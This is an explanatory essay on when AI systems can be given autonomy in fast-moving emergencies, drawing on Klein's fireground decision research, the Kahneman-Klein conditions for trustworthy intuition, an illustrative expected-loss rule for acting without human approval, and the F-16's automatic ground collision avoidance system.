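# When AI Should Act Alone in Fast-Moving Emergencies

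## How experienced commanders decide in seconds

Some emergencies develop too fast for the people in charge to confer. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), an interview study that the US Army commissioned to learn how skilled people decide under extreme time pressure, describes one such case from the 1980s. An American fire officer led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what looked like the main fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, so he backed off and tried again. He then noticed that the house was growing intensely hot but was very quiet. He didn't know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was actually in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of their leaving.

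Nobody outside the house could have checked that order in time. AI systems now raise the same difficulty. They can often react in a fraction of a second, while a person may need a minute to read an alert, understand it and agree, which is too long in some emergencies. Waiting for a person can then do more harm than a mistake would. People who build and use fighter jets, missile batteries, driverless taxis, firefighting drones and the software agents that repair computer networks therefore have to decide when to trust an AI system with autonomy in such an emergency, meaning permission to carry out an action without a person approving it first.

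Naturalistic decision making, or NDM, is the study of how experienced people decide in real settings with time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. Its researchers have studied naval officers, airline pilots, nurses and nuclear plant operators, among others. According to Klein's *Naturalistic Decision Making* (2008), earlier research mostly used tidy laboratory tasks to measure how far people fell short of an ideal choice, so by the late 1980s psychologists had a fairly clear idea of how people did not decide but a poor idea of how they did. The field held its first conference in 1989, a year after the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down. That disaster drew the Navy's interest to this kind of work.

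### The fireground study

Textbook decision analysis takes too long to use at a fire. As *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes it, the decision maker lists every course of action and its possible outcomes, gives each outcome a value and a probability, multiplies the two, adds up the products for each course of action, and picks the one with the largest total. When the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues began studying fire commanders, they hypothesized that commanders would use a shortened version and compare just two options. They thought this was a bold guess, but the commanders did even less comparing than that.

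The first fire chief Klein interviewed warned him that their conversation would be short because "I don't make decisions." The chief said he just followed protocol, but when Klein asked to see it, he admitted that it was not written down. The anecdote appears in *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* by ShadowBox Training, a company that sells decision training and so has a commercial interest in the theory. But the 1988 report likewise found that officers rarely saw themselves as choosing anything.

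So the team had to identify the officers' decisions itself. It interviewed 26 officers about 32 difficult incidents. The officers averaged 23 years of firefighting, and each had at least 12. Each officer first told the whole story without interruption. The interviewers then went through it again along a timeline, asking what he had seen and known at each moment, what he wanted to achieve and what else he might have done. They marked a "decision point" wherever a reasonable alternative existed, even if the officer had not thought of it at the time. Often he had not, and the interviewers asked about options a novice might foolishly consider, or suggested some themselves.

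Klein and colleagues examined 156 decision points faced by fire officers. They found any sign that the officer had compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of them. At over 80%, the officer had recognised the situation as a familiar type and gone straight to the action that usually goes with it. The researchers call such a remembered type a prototype, a composite of many similar fires in which the individual cases have blurred together. They had expected officers to reason from one particular past fire to the present one, but found only three instances of anything like that. In one, a commander saw a billboard near the roof of a burning apartment building, remembered another billboard that had fallen, and had the crowd moved back.

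The officers made roughly four in five of their decisions in under a minute, many of them in under thirty seconds. These times are estimates from memory and cover only the choice of an action. Klein and colleagues concede that they left out the time the commander needed to make sense of the scene, which in many cases was the most important part of the decision. The claim that experts "decide in seconds" therefore describes only the last stage of a process that may have begun when the engine turned into the street.

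One incident went very differently. In midwinter, a storage tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and sent up flames more than fifty feet high. Fire chiefs from six small towns responded, and none had ever seen anything like it. Despite decades of service, they were novices at this fire because they had no prototype to match it to. They argued over every step, floundered for two days, took the third off to plan, and finally called in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do. "Our heads were like stone," the commander said. The blaze took a week to contain. This one fire accounted for eight of the 18 decision points that the researchers classed as deliberate comparison.

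### The recognition-primed decision model

The team used the interviews to build a model of how the officers made decisions. In a recognition-primed decision (RPD), an expert recognises a situation as familiar, thinks of one workable action, imagines carrying it out to check that it would work, and then acts.

The commander first takes in the colour of the smoke, the type of building, the wind and the people at the windows, and judges whether the situation is familiar. If it is, he has an immediate sense of which cues to watch, which goals are realistic, what should happen next and what is typically done. His expectations also help him notice when he has misread the situation. At a plastics factory, one officer aimed his hoses at the source of the smoke and waited for the smoke to turn whitish, which should happen within thirty to sixty seconds if the water is reaching the seat of the fire.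 The smoke didn't change, so he concluded that the fire was burning further inside and changed his plan.

When expectations fail like this, or when the scene was never familiar, the expert looks for more information and reassesses the situation. In a harder case, he may try to build one or more stories that account for all the odd facts, and judge which is most coherent. The officer in the burning house gave his order without building such a story. Klein and colleagues suggest that he noticed a mismatch between this fire and his experience, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together, though he himself credited a "sixth sense". The mismatch was enough reason to get out, even though he never identified the right pattern.

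Once the commander recognises the situation, an action comes to mind. In the simplest cases he just gives the order, as when he sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor and calls a second alarm. If he has a few seconds, he first imagines carrying out the action. One rescue commander arrived at a crashed car with an injured driver trapped inside. Firefighters were shouting for the hydraulic cutter, the standard tool, but he noticed that the roof supports had already snapped and thought the crew might be able to push the roof aside and lift the man out. He pictured the angle of the lift, the support for the driver's back and the turn. After going through it at least twice and finding nothing wrong, he told the crew to go ahead, and the rescue worked.

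When an imagined action fails, the expert modifies it and imagines it again if the flaw looks repairable. Otherwise he tries the next most typical action, continuing until one seems workable. A second rescue shows the whole sequence. A semi-conscious woman hung face down on the metal supports of a road sign at a highway overpass, with two firefighters holding on to her. The commander first considered the standard rescue harness, which fastens from the front. He imagined turning her over to attach it and saw that this would endanger both her and the crew, while attaching it from behind would strain her back. The next standard device, a strap, also fastened from the front, and he couldn't think of a variation simple enough to talk his crew through. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten from behind with one buckle. He imagined using one,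 thought it would work, and sent for it. The whole process took less than a minute, and he never compared two options side by side.

Ladder belts are made for burly firefighters in heavy coats, and the woman was slight. She slipped through the belt as the crew lowered her and fell, luckily into the arms of another crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that he could have used a plain rope, but he hadn't considered it because rescuers no longer thought of rope as a rescue tool. An expert who works this way stops at the first option that seems good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing", and will miss any flaw he fails to imagine.

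Klein argues that the two parts of this method make up for each other's weaknesses. Pattern matching alone would be too risky because it sometimes suggests flawed actions, while full deliberation would take so long that the fire would grow out of control. The commander also always has an action ready, even if he has to cut the process short. All this depends on the first idea usually being a decent one, which Klein and other colleagues tested on chess players in 1995. They found that the first moves the players thought of were much better than chance. Chess is very different from firefighting, but researchers can grade how good each move is.

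### Where recognition gives way to comparison

If recognition comes from experience, less experienced commanders should have to reason more. In 1987, Calderwood, Crandall and Klein compared very experienced fireground commanders with relatively inexperienced ones. According to the summary in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990), the less experienced group deliberated more over options and relied less on recognition. When commanders in the study stopped to think, they were more often trying to work out what was happening than deciding what to do.

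Taynor and colleagues applied the theory to a much larger operation, in which some 4,000 people fought about twenty forest fires, the largest covering more than 18,000 acres. Two observers lived in the camps for eight days. The team studied 17 managers with a median of 24 years' experience and collected 110 decision points. The managers seldom saw the flames. At 88% of the decision points they relied on what others told them, often over a radio network that was overloaded or briefly out of service. They also had more time. The median decision took between five minutes and an hour, although nearly a third took less than thirty seconds.

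The researchers split the decisions into two kinds. Functional decisions fell within a manager's own job, such as where to cut a fire line or when to close a road. The pattern changed for organisational decisions, which depended on other people's aims and reactions. One example was how to divide the fires between teams when the division would affect each fire's claim on scarce national resources.

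| Share of decision points | Functional | Organisational |
|---|---|---|
| Manager compared options | 38% | 61% |
| Action came to mind automatically | 49% | 26% |
| Recognition both of the situation and of the action | 56% | 39% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the one in the third could well be due to chance. Taynor and colleagues attribute the differences to expertise. Managers work their way up from the fire line, so they know more about fire than about negotiation, and they have to compare options where they know less. This explanation is plausible and fits the evidence from the novices and the pumping station. But managers may also compare options when many parties are involved, however skilled they are, and a study of 17 people cannot separate the two explanations.

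Even within the same kind of work, a commander may act on recognition one moment and deliberate the next. One manager had led 80 people down to a creek bed to escape an advancing fire. When he saw the resting crew staring at their surroundings, he immediately ordered them to clear the brush, to keep them from brooding and to make room for their fire shelters. He did not deliberate. He then had to decide whether to stay put. A bare cliff protected the crew on one side, but burning logs might roll off the top. He sent a scout downstream, spent several minutes comparing the crew's position with the one downstream, and moved everyone on. For reasons like these, the share of purely recognitional decisions varies across NDM studies. *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997) puts it at 50% to 95%, depending on who was deciding and what they were deciding.

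### Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Much of the skill in these cases is perceptual. A roof that is about to collapse feels spongy, but every roof feels spongy to inexperienced firefighters, so advice to leave a roof that is about to collapse is useless to them.

The best-known example outside the fire service is Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could identify babies who were developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. The researchers asked them to recall specific babies and shifts, much as Klein's team had done with fires, and drew up a list of cues from their accounts. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report that some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and that a few were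 the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the cues became the basis of a course for nurses new to neonatal intensive care.

Intuition in this sense means recognising a familiar pattern, which brings a judgement to mind without deliberate reasoning. With patient questioning, an outsider can recover at least part of the pattern, write it down and teach it. This matters for machines too, because designers may never think to include a sensor for a cue that nobody has recorded. However, a nurse's correct early warning doesn't show how good her judgement was. We would need to know both how many of her warnings were correct and how many healthy babies she worried about.

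### What the interviews cannot show

The fireground research has the same gap. Klein and colleagues state that they were studying how commanders decide, not whether the decisions were correct. They saw that commanders sometimes made errors of judgement and tended to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up the building, but they did not record how often decisions were right. The 80% figure is the share of decision points at which officers relied on recognition, not a success rate.

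Part of the trouble is that NDM researchers mostly study tasks without a known right answer, so the strategies of experts, as Klein puts it, "are treated as the standard." Kahneman and Klein say that researchers in the field usually rely on peers to identify the experts. Firefighters, for example, will remark that a fire would not have spread so far if a certain captain had been there. Peers may well be right, and they have often seen the results. Still, Klein and MacGregor warn that years of service and rank, which institutions use to recognise expertise, do not always reflect performance.

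The evidence also relies on memory. The officers described their own thinking after the event, sometimes years later, and psychologists had already shown in the 1970s that people can be quite wrong about what moved them. Even in the wildland study, where observers were on the spot, they managed to question managers at the moment of decision only five times. Klein and colleagues argued that the officers weren't just telling interviewers what they wanted to hear, because the interviewers had first pressed for evidence of deliberate comparison and the officers firmly insisted that they had made none. The coding is easier to doubt, because the team that held the theory also classified the decisions, and in the fireground study it checked only informally whether two coders would agree. (The wildland team did test this, on 18 decision points, and found agreement of around 90%.) The 1988 report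 openly acknowledges these problems and presents its data as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

Raanan Lipshitz reviewed nine models of real-world decision making for *Decision Making in Action* (1993), which Klein helped to edit, and observed that researchers tended to find the kind of decision their subjects were suited to make. Those who studied jurors found people building stories, because a jury's task is to establish what happened. Klein found people deciding by recognition because he studied proficient practitioners.

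Even after these objections, the description of how experienced people act when they have no time to compare options remains fairly well supported. But whether their judgement deserves trust depends on how reliably the cues predict what comes next and how much chance the person has had to learn them. An engineer who built a machine to decide as these commanders do would still have to measure how often the machine was right.

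### Approval, veto and review

How much autonomy a fire commander gives a crew depends partly on how well they know each other. One commander in the 1988 study sent crews into a burning apartment, who then reported that they were retreating because it was too dangerous. He accepted their judgement without going to look. At the plastics factory, by contrast, a captain on the roof reported that the fire was getting out of control in a back section that the commander could not see. The two were not used to working together, and the commander gave the report little weight, so the captain had to climb down and repeat it in person.

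With a machine, somebody has to decide in advance how people will oversee it. Under approval, a person must agree before the system acts. A banking app, for example, prepares a transfer but sends nothing until the customer confirms it. Under veto, the system acts by itself and a person can stop it while it runs. For example, a watch may detect a hard fall, start a countdown and call an ambulance unless the wearer cancels. Under review, a person checks the system's actions afterwards, as when someone looks through the junk folder to see what the spam filter has removed. In the house with the basement fire, an approval that took longer than a minute would have come too late, and a review would have taken place after the floor had collapsed.

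A person overrides a system by stopping, reversing or replacing what it is doing, as a driver does by braking while cruise control is holding the car's speed. The driver has to watch the road to know when to brake, and automation makes that harder. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to stop watching for trouble, because the system seems to be handling the task, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. It can weaken any of these arrangements. For example, a bank customer who taps "confirm" without reading the amount has approved the transfer without checking it.

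## When fast judgement deserves trust, in a person or a machine

Gary Klein became known for studying the successes of expert intuition. He and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was known partly for studying its failures, spent several years working out where they disagreed. They had expected to find many disagreements but found few, and they subtitled their 2009 paper "A Failure to Disagree".

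Kahneman's doubts went back to the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After some field tests and an interview, he felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how the candidate would perform in training and in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that these predictions were almost worthless, yet his feeling of knowing each candidate was as strong as ever. Kahneman called this the "illusion of validity". The fire officers also felt that they simply knew what to do, which raises the question of whether their confidence was any better founded.

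### Valid cues and enough practice

Both men accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is simply recognition. Skilled intuition therefore requires cues that predict something and a person who has had the chance to learn them.

In a high-validity environment, observable cues reliably indicate what will happen next or what an action will achieve. A building that is about to collapse very probably gives early signs, and so does a baby who is developing an infection, even if nobody can yet list them. Public information doesn't predict the price of a single share, because traders would already have acted on any information that did. Long-range political forecasting is also unreliable. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found, after some fifteen years of work, that highly educated experts forecast political events no more accurately than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein illustrate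 the difficulty by asking the reader to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but her choices reliably improve her odds and she gets better with practice.

Reliable fast judgement requires long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. One estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, while a child learns to tell dogs from cats with far less. Fire commanders learn from the fires they have fought and from imagining and discussing others. But firefighters may still face a situation they have had no opportunity to learn. Kahneman and Klein's example is a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost their heat shielding.

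Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

The test leaves out how sure the expert feels, because sound and unsound intuitions come to mind in the same way. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. The right answer is 5 cents. Checking takes a moment, but about half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT get it wrong, as do up to 90% at less selective ones. Confidence also tends to depend more on whether the evidence is consistent than on how good it is. Three alarms that draw on the same faulty sensor will agree, and an operator who doesn't know they share it may feel very sure.

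### Misleading feedback and patchy skill

In some settings, experience makes people's judgement worse. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls these wicked environments, because people learn the wrong lessons from the feedback they get. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked patients by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

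Expertise can also be fractionated, meaning that someone is skilled at some tasks in a job but not at others, with no clear boundary between them. An auditor may be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on many occupations and found expertise in test pilots, livestock judges and chess masters, among others, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein think most professions would appear on both if researchers looked task by task.

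Both outsiders and experts find it hard to see where an expert's competence ends. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) offers an explanation for why experts miss it. A novice's hunches are weak, so he stops to think. An expert working outside her field may still get a strong, quick hunch because the new problem superficially resembles familiar ones, so she feels no need to check it.

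Klein is more hopeful, because he regards noticing that a case is strange as a mark of real expertise. He and his co-author reconcile their views by observing that experts can often tell when a situation breaks a familiar pattern, but are poor at telling which of their own intuitions rest on skill. The officer who ordered his crew out of the house with the basement fire had noticed something odd about the fire, and he did not need to judge how reliable his hunch was.

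### Is firefighting a wicked environment?

Kahneman and Klein say that firefighters and doctors work in environments of "fairly high validity", and they count warfare as both highly valid and very uncertain. In *Expertise*, the bioethicist Jamie Carlin Watson uses Hogarth's distinction between kind and wicked learning environments and reaches the opposite conclusion, classing firefighting and military command as wicked.

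This dispute is partly about what "wicked" means. Watson calls an environment wicked if feedback comes late or does not closely match competence, which is a much looser standard than requiring feedback to mislead. Kahneman and Klein also mainly judge the cues, while Watson judges the feedback, and a job can have good cues but poor feedback.

Firefighting seems to have some tasks of each kind. When the officer at the plastics factory aimed his hoses at the smoke, he could expect to learn within a minute whether the water was reaching the fire. A commander who keeps a crew inside a weakened building learns much less. If the building happens to stand, he may conclude that he judged it well when he was only lucky. That could help explain why the commanders in the 1988 study tended to keep fighting a fire after they should have given up the building, though the study did not test this. It makes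 more sense to ask whether each task is wicked than whether the whole profession is.

Watson wants experts in wicked environments to slow down and reason explicitly about what is unusual. Hospitals teach young doctors to do this by making them defend their decisions. The advice is good for internal medicine, but a fire commander with thirty seconds to decide can't follow it, so the slow thinking has to be done beforehand, in training or in writing the rules the crew will use.

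### Where formulas beat people

The case for replacing human judgement is much older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared forecasts by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts from simple statistical formulas. The formulas used only part of the information the professionals had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

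Grove, Zald and colleagues later pooled 136 such comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula was better in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and there was no difference in 65. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove and colleagues found that formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so 63 studies, or 46%, is close to the top of that range.

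These studies are only loosely relevant to emergencies. Formulas won most clearly on tasks such as predicting college grades, diagnosing throat infections and forecasting who would leave a job, none of which has to be done in seconds. Grove and Meehl also say in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that they are comparing two ways of combining a given set of data, so in both cases someone has already decided what to measure.

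Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. In a 1970 study, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It contained no information that the clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer to the same scores.

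Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people in two situations. The first is when validity is very low, as in predicting which few borrowers will default on a loan. People miss the weak cues or use them inconsistently, while a formula can find them and apply them every time. The formula will still often be wrong, but less often than a person. The second is when validity is very high, as with automatic trains at airports, where people know what to do but occasionally stop paying attention. Kahneman and Klein claim no such advantage for the wide range of situations in between, which includes much of a fire commander's work.

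They also accept that using an algorithm in place of human judgement requires:

- confidence that the list of variables is adequate
- a reliable, measurable criterion of success
- a body of similar cases
- benefits that justify the cost
- a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete

In an emergency, the hardest requirements to meet are a body of similar cases and stable conditions. Serious emergencies are rare almost by definition, and they often begin because something has changed.

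Even when all five conditions hold, Kahneman and Klein want people to keep monitoring the algorithm's performance and any relevant changes in its environment. They admit that automation bias makes this difficult. But this kind of supervision does not require a person to approve each action. For example, an airport train runs without anyone approving each departure, while engineers monitor the whole system.

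### What carries over to a learned system

Meehl's formulas used a handful of variables that people had chosen. A neural network learns its own patterns from many examples, which makes it more like a chess master. In *A naturalistic decision making perspective on studying intuitive decision making*, Klein (2015) reports that NDM researchers define intuition as relying on large numbers of patterns, which would fit many neural networks fairly well.

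*Bongard* (2026) describes "System One models", which the company TypeSafe AI named after Kahneman's term for fast, automatic thinking. Software projects use them instead of large language models for jobs such as scoring, filtering content and choosing an action. In one service, the first of these models cut the median time per decision by 16% to 26% and the fees per correct result by about 70%. These savings are useful, but a fast answer deserves no more trust than a slow one unless the model has learned from valid cues and sound feedback.

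Machines need valid cues much as people do. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, argue that true expertise can develop only where the links between cues and outcomes are learnable, "whether by humans or algorithms". A machine may pick up regularities that are too faint for people, or use sensors that people don't have, but it can't learn a regularity that doesn't exist.

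Machines need practice too, but they can get much more of it. A commander may see a few hundred serious fires in a career, whereas a machine can run through millions of simulated ones in a week. Later sections discuss how much of the skill learned in simulation carries over to real emergencies. Even real emergencies can give misleading feedback. Suppose an AI system shuts down any pump it predicts will fail. The pump then doesn't fail, and the log records a success, even if the pump was never faulty. Like the typhoid doctor, the system has made its own prediction look correct. Any system meant to prevent disasters has this problem, because a prevented disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

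*Learning to Trust Experience* (2026) studies machine learners that cannot directly observe how reliable their feedback is. In one experiment, a system's performance recovered while an internal measure of its uncertainty remained abnormal. A system may therefore score well on a test even when something has gone wrong in its learning.

Developers can try to avoid bad feedback by training the machine to copy experts. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed specialists about how they judge AI-written answers, then built automated judges to apply the same standards. Their automated judge for the neutrality of news answers scored 0.86 against the experts' consensus, on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. But this score measures agreement, so if the experts share a mistake, a judge that repeats it is counted as correct. A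 machine trained on fire commanders' choices might likewise learn their mistakes, such as staying too long in a burning building.

Goldfarb and colleagues, who all list an affiliation with the evaluation company Forum AI, justify their method by citing the Kahneman-Klein conditions. They say legal reasoning and intelligence analysis arguably include important tasks that meet them. But Shanteau's review had put court judges and intelligence analysts among the poor performers. Both claims could be true of different tasks within the same job, but then someone has to show which tasks meet the conditions.

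### Language models and the objections from NDM

NDM researchers have mostly been sceptical that AI can replace experts. In *The Difference Between Expertise and Experts* (Psychology Today, 2025), Klein rejects the view that language models such as ChatGPT are enough for complex tasks and often more competent than skilled people. He thinks its supporters ignore some key human strengths. The programme notes for *How to Decide* (2026), his interview on Bounce! Conversations with Larry Weeks, list tacit knowledge as something AI can't scrape and curiosity about failure as something it can't replicate.

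Peterson (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that is hard to put into words, and argues that if an expert's knowledge were easy to state, anyone could follow it as a checklist. A language model learns largely from text, so if the text doesn't convey the feel of a spongy roof, a model trained on every firefighting manual will still lack that knowledge.

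This is a serious objection to letting a language model command a fire response based on what it has read. It is much weaker against a system that learns from cameras, radar or temperature readings, which doesn't need anyone to describe the cue to it. Peterson's main example of tacit knowledge is turning left across busy traffic, and driverless taxis now do that every day. And some of the neonatal nurses' tacit knowledge did end up in a training course.

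A more serious difference between people and machines is that the limits of a machine's skill are harder to predict. When a person can do a certain job, we know roughly what else they can do. Someone who can land an airliner in a crosswind can also read a warning sign. Machine skills don't cluster in the same way, so success at a hard task is weaker evidence that the system will manage a related easy one. Fractionated expertise is a problem with people too, but we have less everyday experience to help us guess where a machine's gaps are.

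People in some professions also learn the limits of their competence. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters and engineers typically resist giving opinions outside their field, and suggest that clear feedback and direct consequences for error have taught them to. A machine bears no such consequences, and *Imagining and building wise machines* argues that AI research has neglected metacognition, the ability to reflect on and regulate one's own thinking, which in people includes recognising what they don't know. Language models also write fluently whether or not they are right. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe them as often producing wrong but convincing answers.

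A machine's confidence has one advantage over a fire officer's sixth sense, which is that engineers can test it. If the system attaches a probability to each judgement, they can collect thousands of cases in which it gave 90% and count how often it was right. However, the result applies only to situations like those in the sample.

### A rule for acting alone

Suppose that a system has detected an emergency and has an action ready. It can act now, or it can wait for a person who is less likely to be wrong. A simple rule compares the expected loss from each. The system should act alone if:

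machine error rate × harm of a wrong act < (human error rate × harm of a wrong act) + loss from waiting

Fire commanders have no time for this kind of calculation, but designers can do it months before the emergency. In this invented example, the machine is wrong 8% of the time and the person 3%, a wrong act does 200 units of harm, and waiting does 20 units of harm.

| Situation | Expected loss if the machine acts | Expected loss if it waits | Better choice |
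|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.08 × 200 = 16 | 0.03 × 200 + 20 = 26 | Act alone |
| New, so the machine's error rate rises to 0.25 | 0.25 × 200 = 50 | 0.03 × 200 + 20 = 26 | Wait |
| New, but people can undo the act, so harm falls to 40 | 0.25 × 40 = 10 | 0.03 × 40 + 20 = 21.2 | Act alone |

In the familiar case, the machine should act even though it is nearly three times as likely as the person to be wrong. Under the rule, its error rate may exceed the person's by as much as the loss from waiting divided by the harm, which here is 20/200, or 10 percentage points. It should act alone as long as its error rate is below 13%. When people can undo the act, the limit rises to 53%, so even a machine that is wrong half the time should act. This assumes somebody notices the mistake and reverses it before the harm exceeds 40.

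The conclusion that the machine should wait in the new situation assumes that the person is still wrong only 3% of the time, which is optimistic. The six fire chiefs at the burning oil tank were experienced, and they floundered for two days. If novelty raises the person's error rate above 15%, the loss from waiting exceeds 50 units and the machine should act. If the situation is new to the machine but familiar to the person, the case for waiting is strong.

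The rule also makes it easy to use the wrong error rate. The right one is the chance that this particular action is a mistake, which for rare emergencies can be far higher than the share of all situations that the system misjudges. Suppose a system checks 10,000 situations, of which 10 are real emergencies. It catches all 10 and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest, which is about 100 false alarms. If it acts on every alarm, about 91% of its actions are wrong, even though it misjudges only about 1% of all situations.

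The rule makes other simplifications, which matter more in some emergencies than in others. It uses a single figure for harm, although failing to act on a real fire and flooding a building that isn't burning do very different damage. It treats the harm from waiting as fixed, although a fire that does 20 units of harm in the first minute may do 200 in the fifth. It considers one decision at a time, although a thousand copies of the same software may all make the same mistake at about the same time. It also leaves out the gradual loss of human skill if people stop making these decisions, which Klein's 2026 interview also covered.

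Sometimes "error" has no agreed meaning. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) points out that triage of critical casualties often has no single right answer, and expert decision makers disagree. *What's Informing Trust and Adoption?* (2026) questions whether "rationalistic" approaches suit the adoption of AI in defence, and recommends studying AI in the workplaces where people use it. Such studies could supply better numbers for the rule, and might show that people usually take longer to answer than they are supposed to, such as five minutes instead of one.

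The most serious gap is that nobody knows the machine's error rate in a new situation. The 0.25 in the table is a guess, and the true figure could be 0.1 or 0.9. Designers only need to know whether the rate is above or below the limit, but even that takes evidence. A system with a true error rate of 13% would have a little under a 5% chance of handling 22 independent cases without a mistake. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below the limit, testers would therefore need about 22 flawless trials in situations of the same kind, but a new situation doesn't have that many precedents.

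The system must also detect when a situation is new. If it can't, its overall error rate is a mixture of 8% and 25%, and stays below 13% only if fewer than about 29% of the emergencies it faces are new. Designers can keep that share down by giving the machine a very narrow job in surroundings that change little, so that engineers can test it on nearly everything it is likely to face.

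## Aircraft that take control from the pilot: ground collision avoidance and emergency landing

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is used on the US Air Force's F-16 and F-35 fighters. When an aircraft is about to fly into the ground, the system takes control, steers it clear and returns control to the pilot. It doesn't wait for approval, because a pilot who needs it has usually passed out, become disoriented or become absorbed in something else. Its task is very narrow and stable, since it only has to avoid terrain, which doesn't move.

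Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force figures in DVIDS's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Most earlier safety systems only warned the pilot, and a member of the programme quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2016 said the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed as earlier systems came in. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains why warnings aren't enough: false alarms teach pilots to distrust them, an unconscious pilot can't respond, and a disoriented pilot may respond with the wrong manoeuvre.

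### From terrain map to pull-up

Mark Skoog, who managed the project for NASA, describes how the system works in a 2009 briefing, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*. The computer continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The path starts with a short delay, in which the aircraft carries on as before, followed by a roll to wings level, a pull of 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a straight climb. The calculation allows for the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

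The computer then compares this path with a stored map of terrain heights. It scans the area ahead, sorts the points into bands by distance and keeps only the highest point in each band, which reduces the terrain to a single outline. This method is cautious because it treats a peak off to one side as if it were directly in the aircraft's way.

The predicted recovery path and the terrain outline will not be exactly right, so the system adds allowances for errors in the navigation, the map and the autopilot. When the recovery path would only just clear the outline, and the system finds no fault in its own data, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. Two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's display move toward each other as that moment approaches. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-35 version warns the pilot and flies the aircraft up if the pilot does not respond. Once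 the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot has control again.

A student pilot with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out in a hard turn and went into a 55-degree dive. The instructor shouted into the radio and got no answer, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US government employees. The ground collision avoidance system rolled the F-16 upright and began to lift its nose. The student came round during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick.

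### Why avoiding the ground comes third

The engineers ranked Auto GCAS's three design requirements. The system must first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot's mission, and only then prevent collisions. According to the FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction*, a guide linked to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), this ranking means that the system does nothing unless it can confirm that the danger is real and that acting would make things safer.

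A system built to prevent collisions must also avoid interrupting pilots unnecessarily, because fighter pilots dive toward the ground and fly low through valleys on purpose. If the system kept interrupting them, they would switch it off and lose its protection.

The engineers had to find out how late a recovery must start for pilots not to resent it. In the experiment Lyons and colleagues describe, pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. Each then rated how anxious they had felt, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers used the results to define the window of time in which the system has to act, which they called the "nuisance budget". It starts when pilots would no longer find a recovery premature and ends when the aircraft's hardest pull would only just clear the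 ground.

Earlier designs had problems partly because they measured danger by height, and a height that is ample in level flight, such as 500 feet, is far too low in a steep dive. When the researchers measured the time remaining instead, they found that a single equation roughly fitted the pilots' limits, whatever the aircraft.

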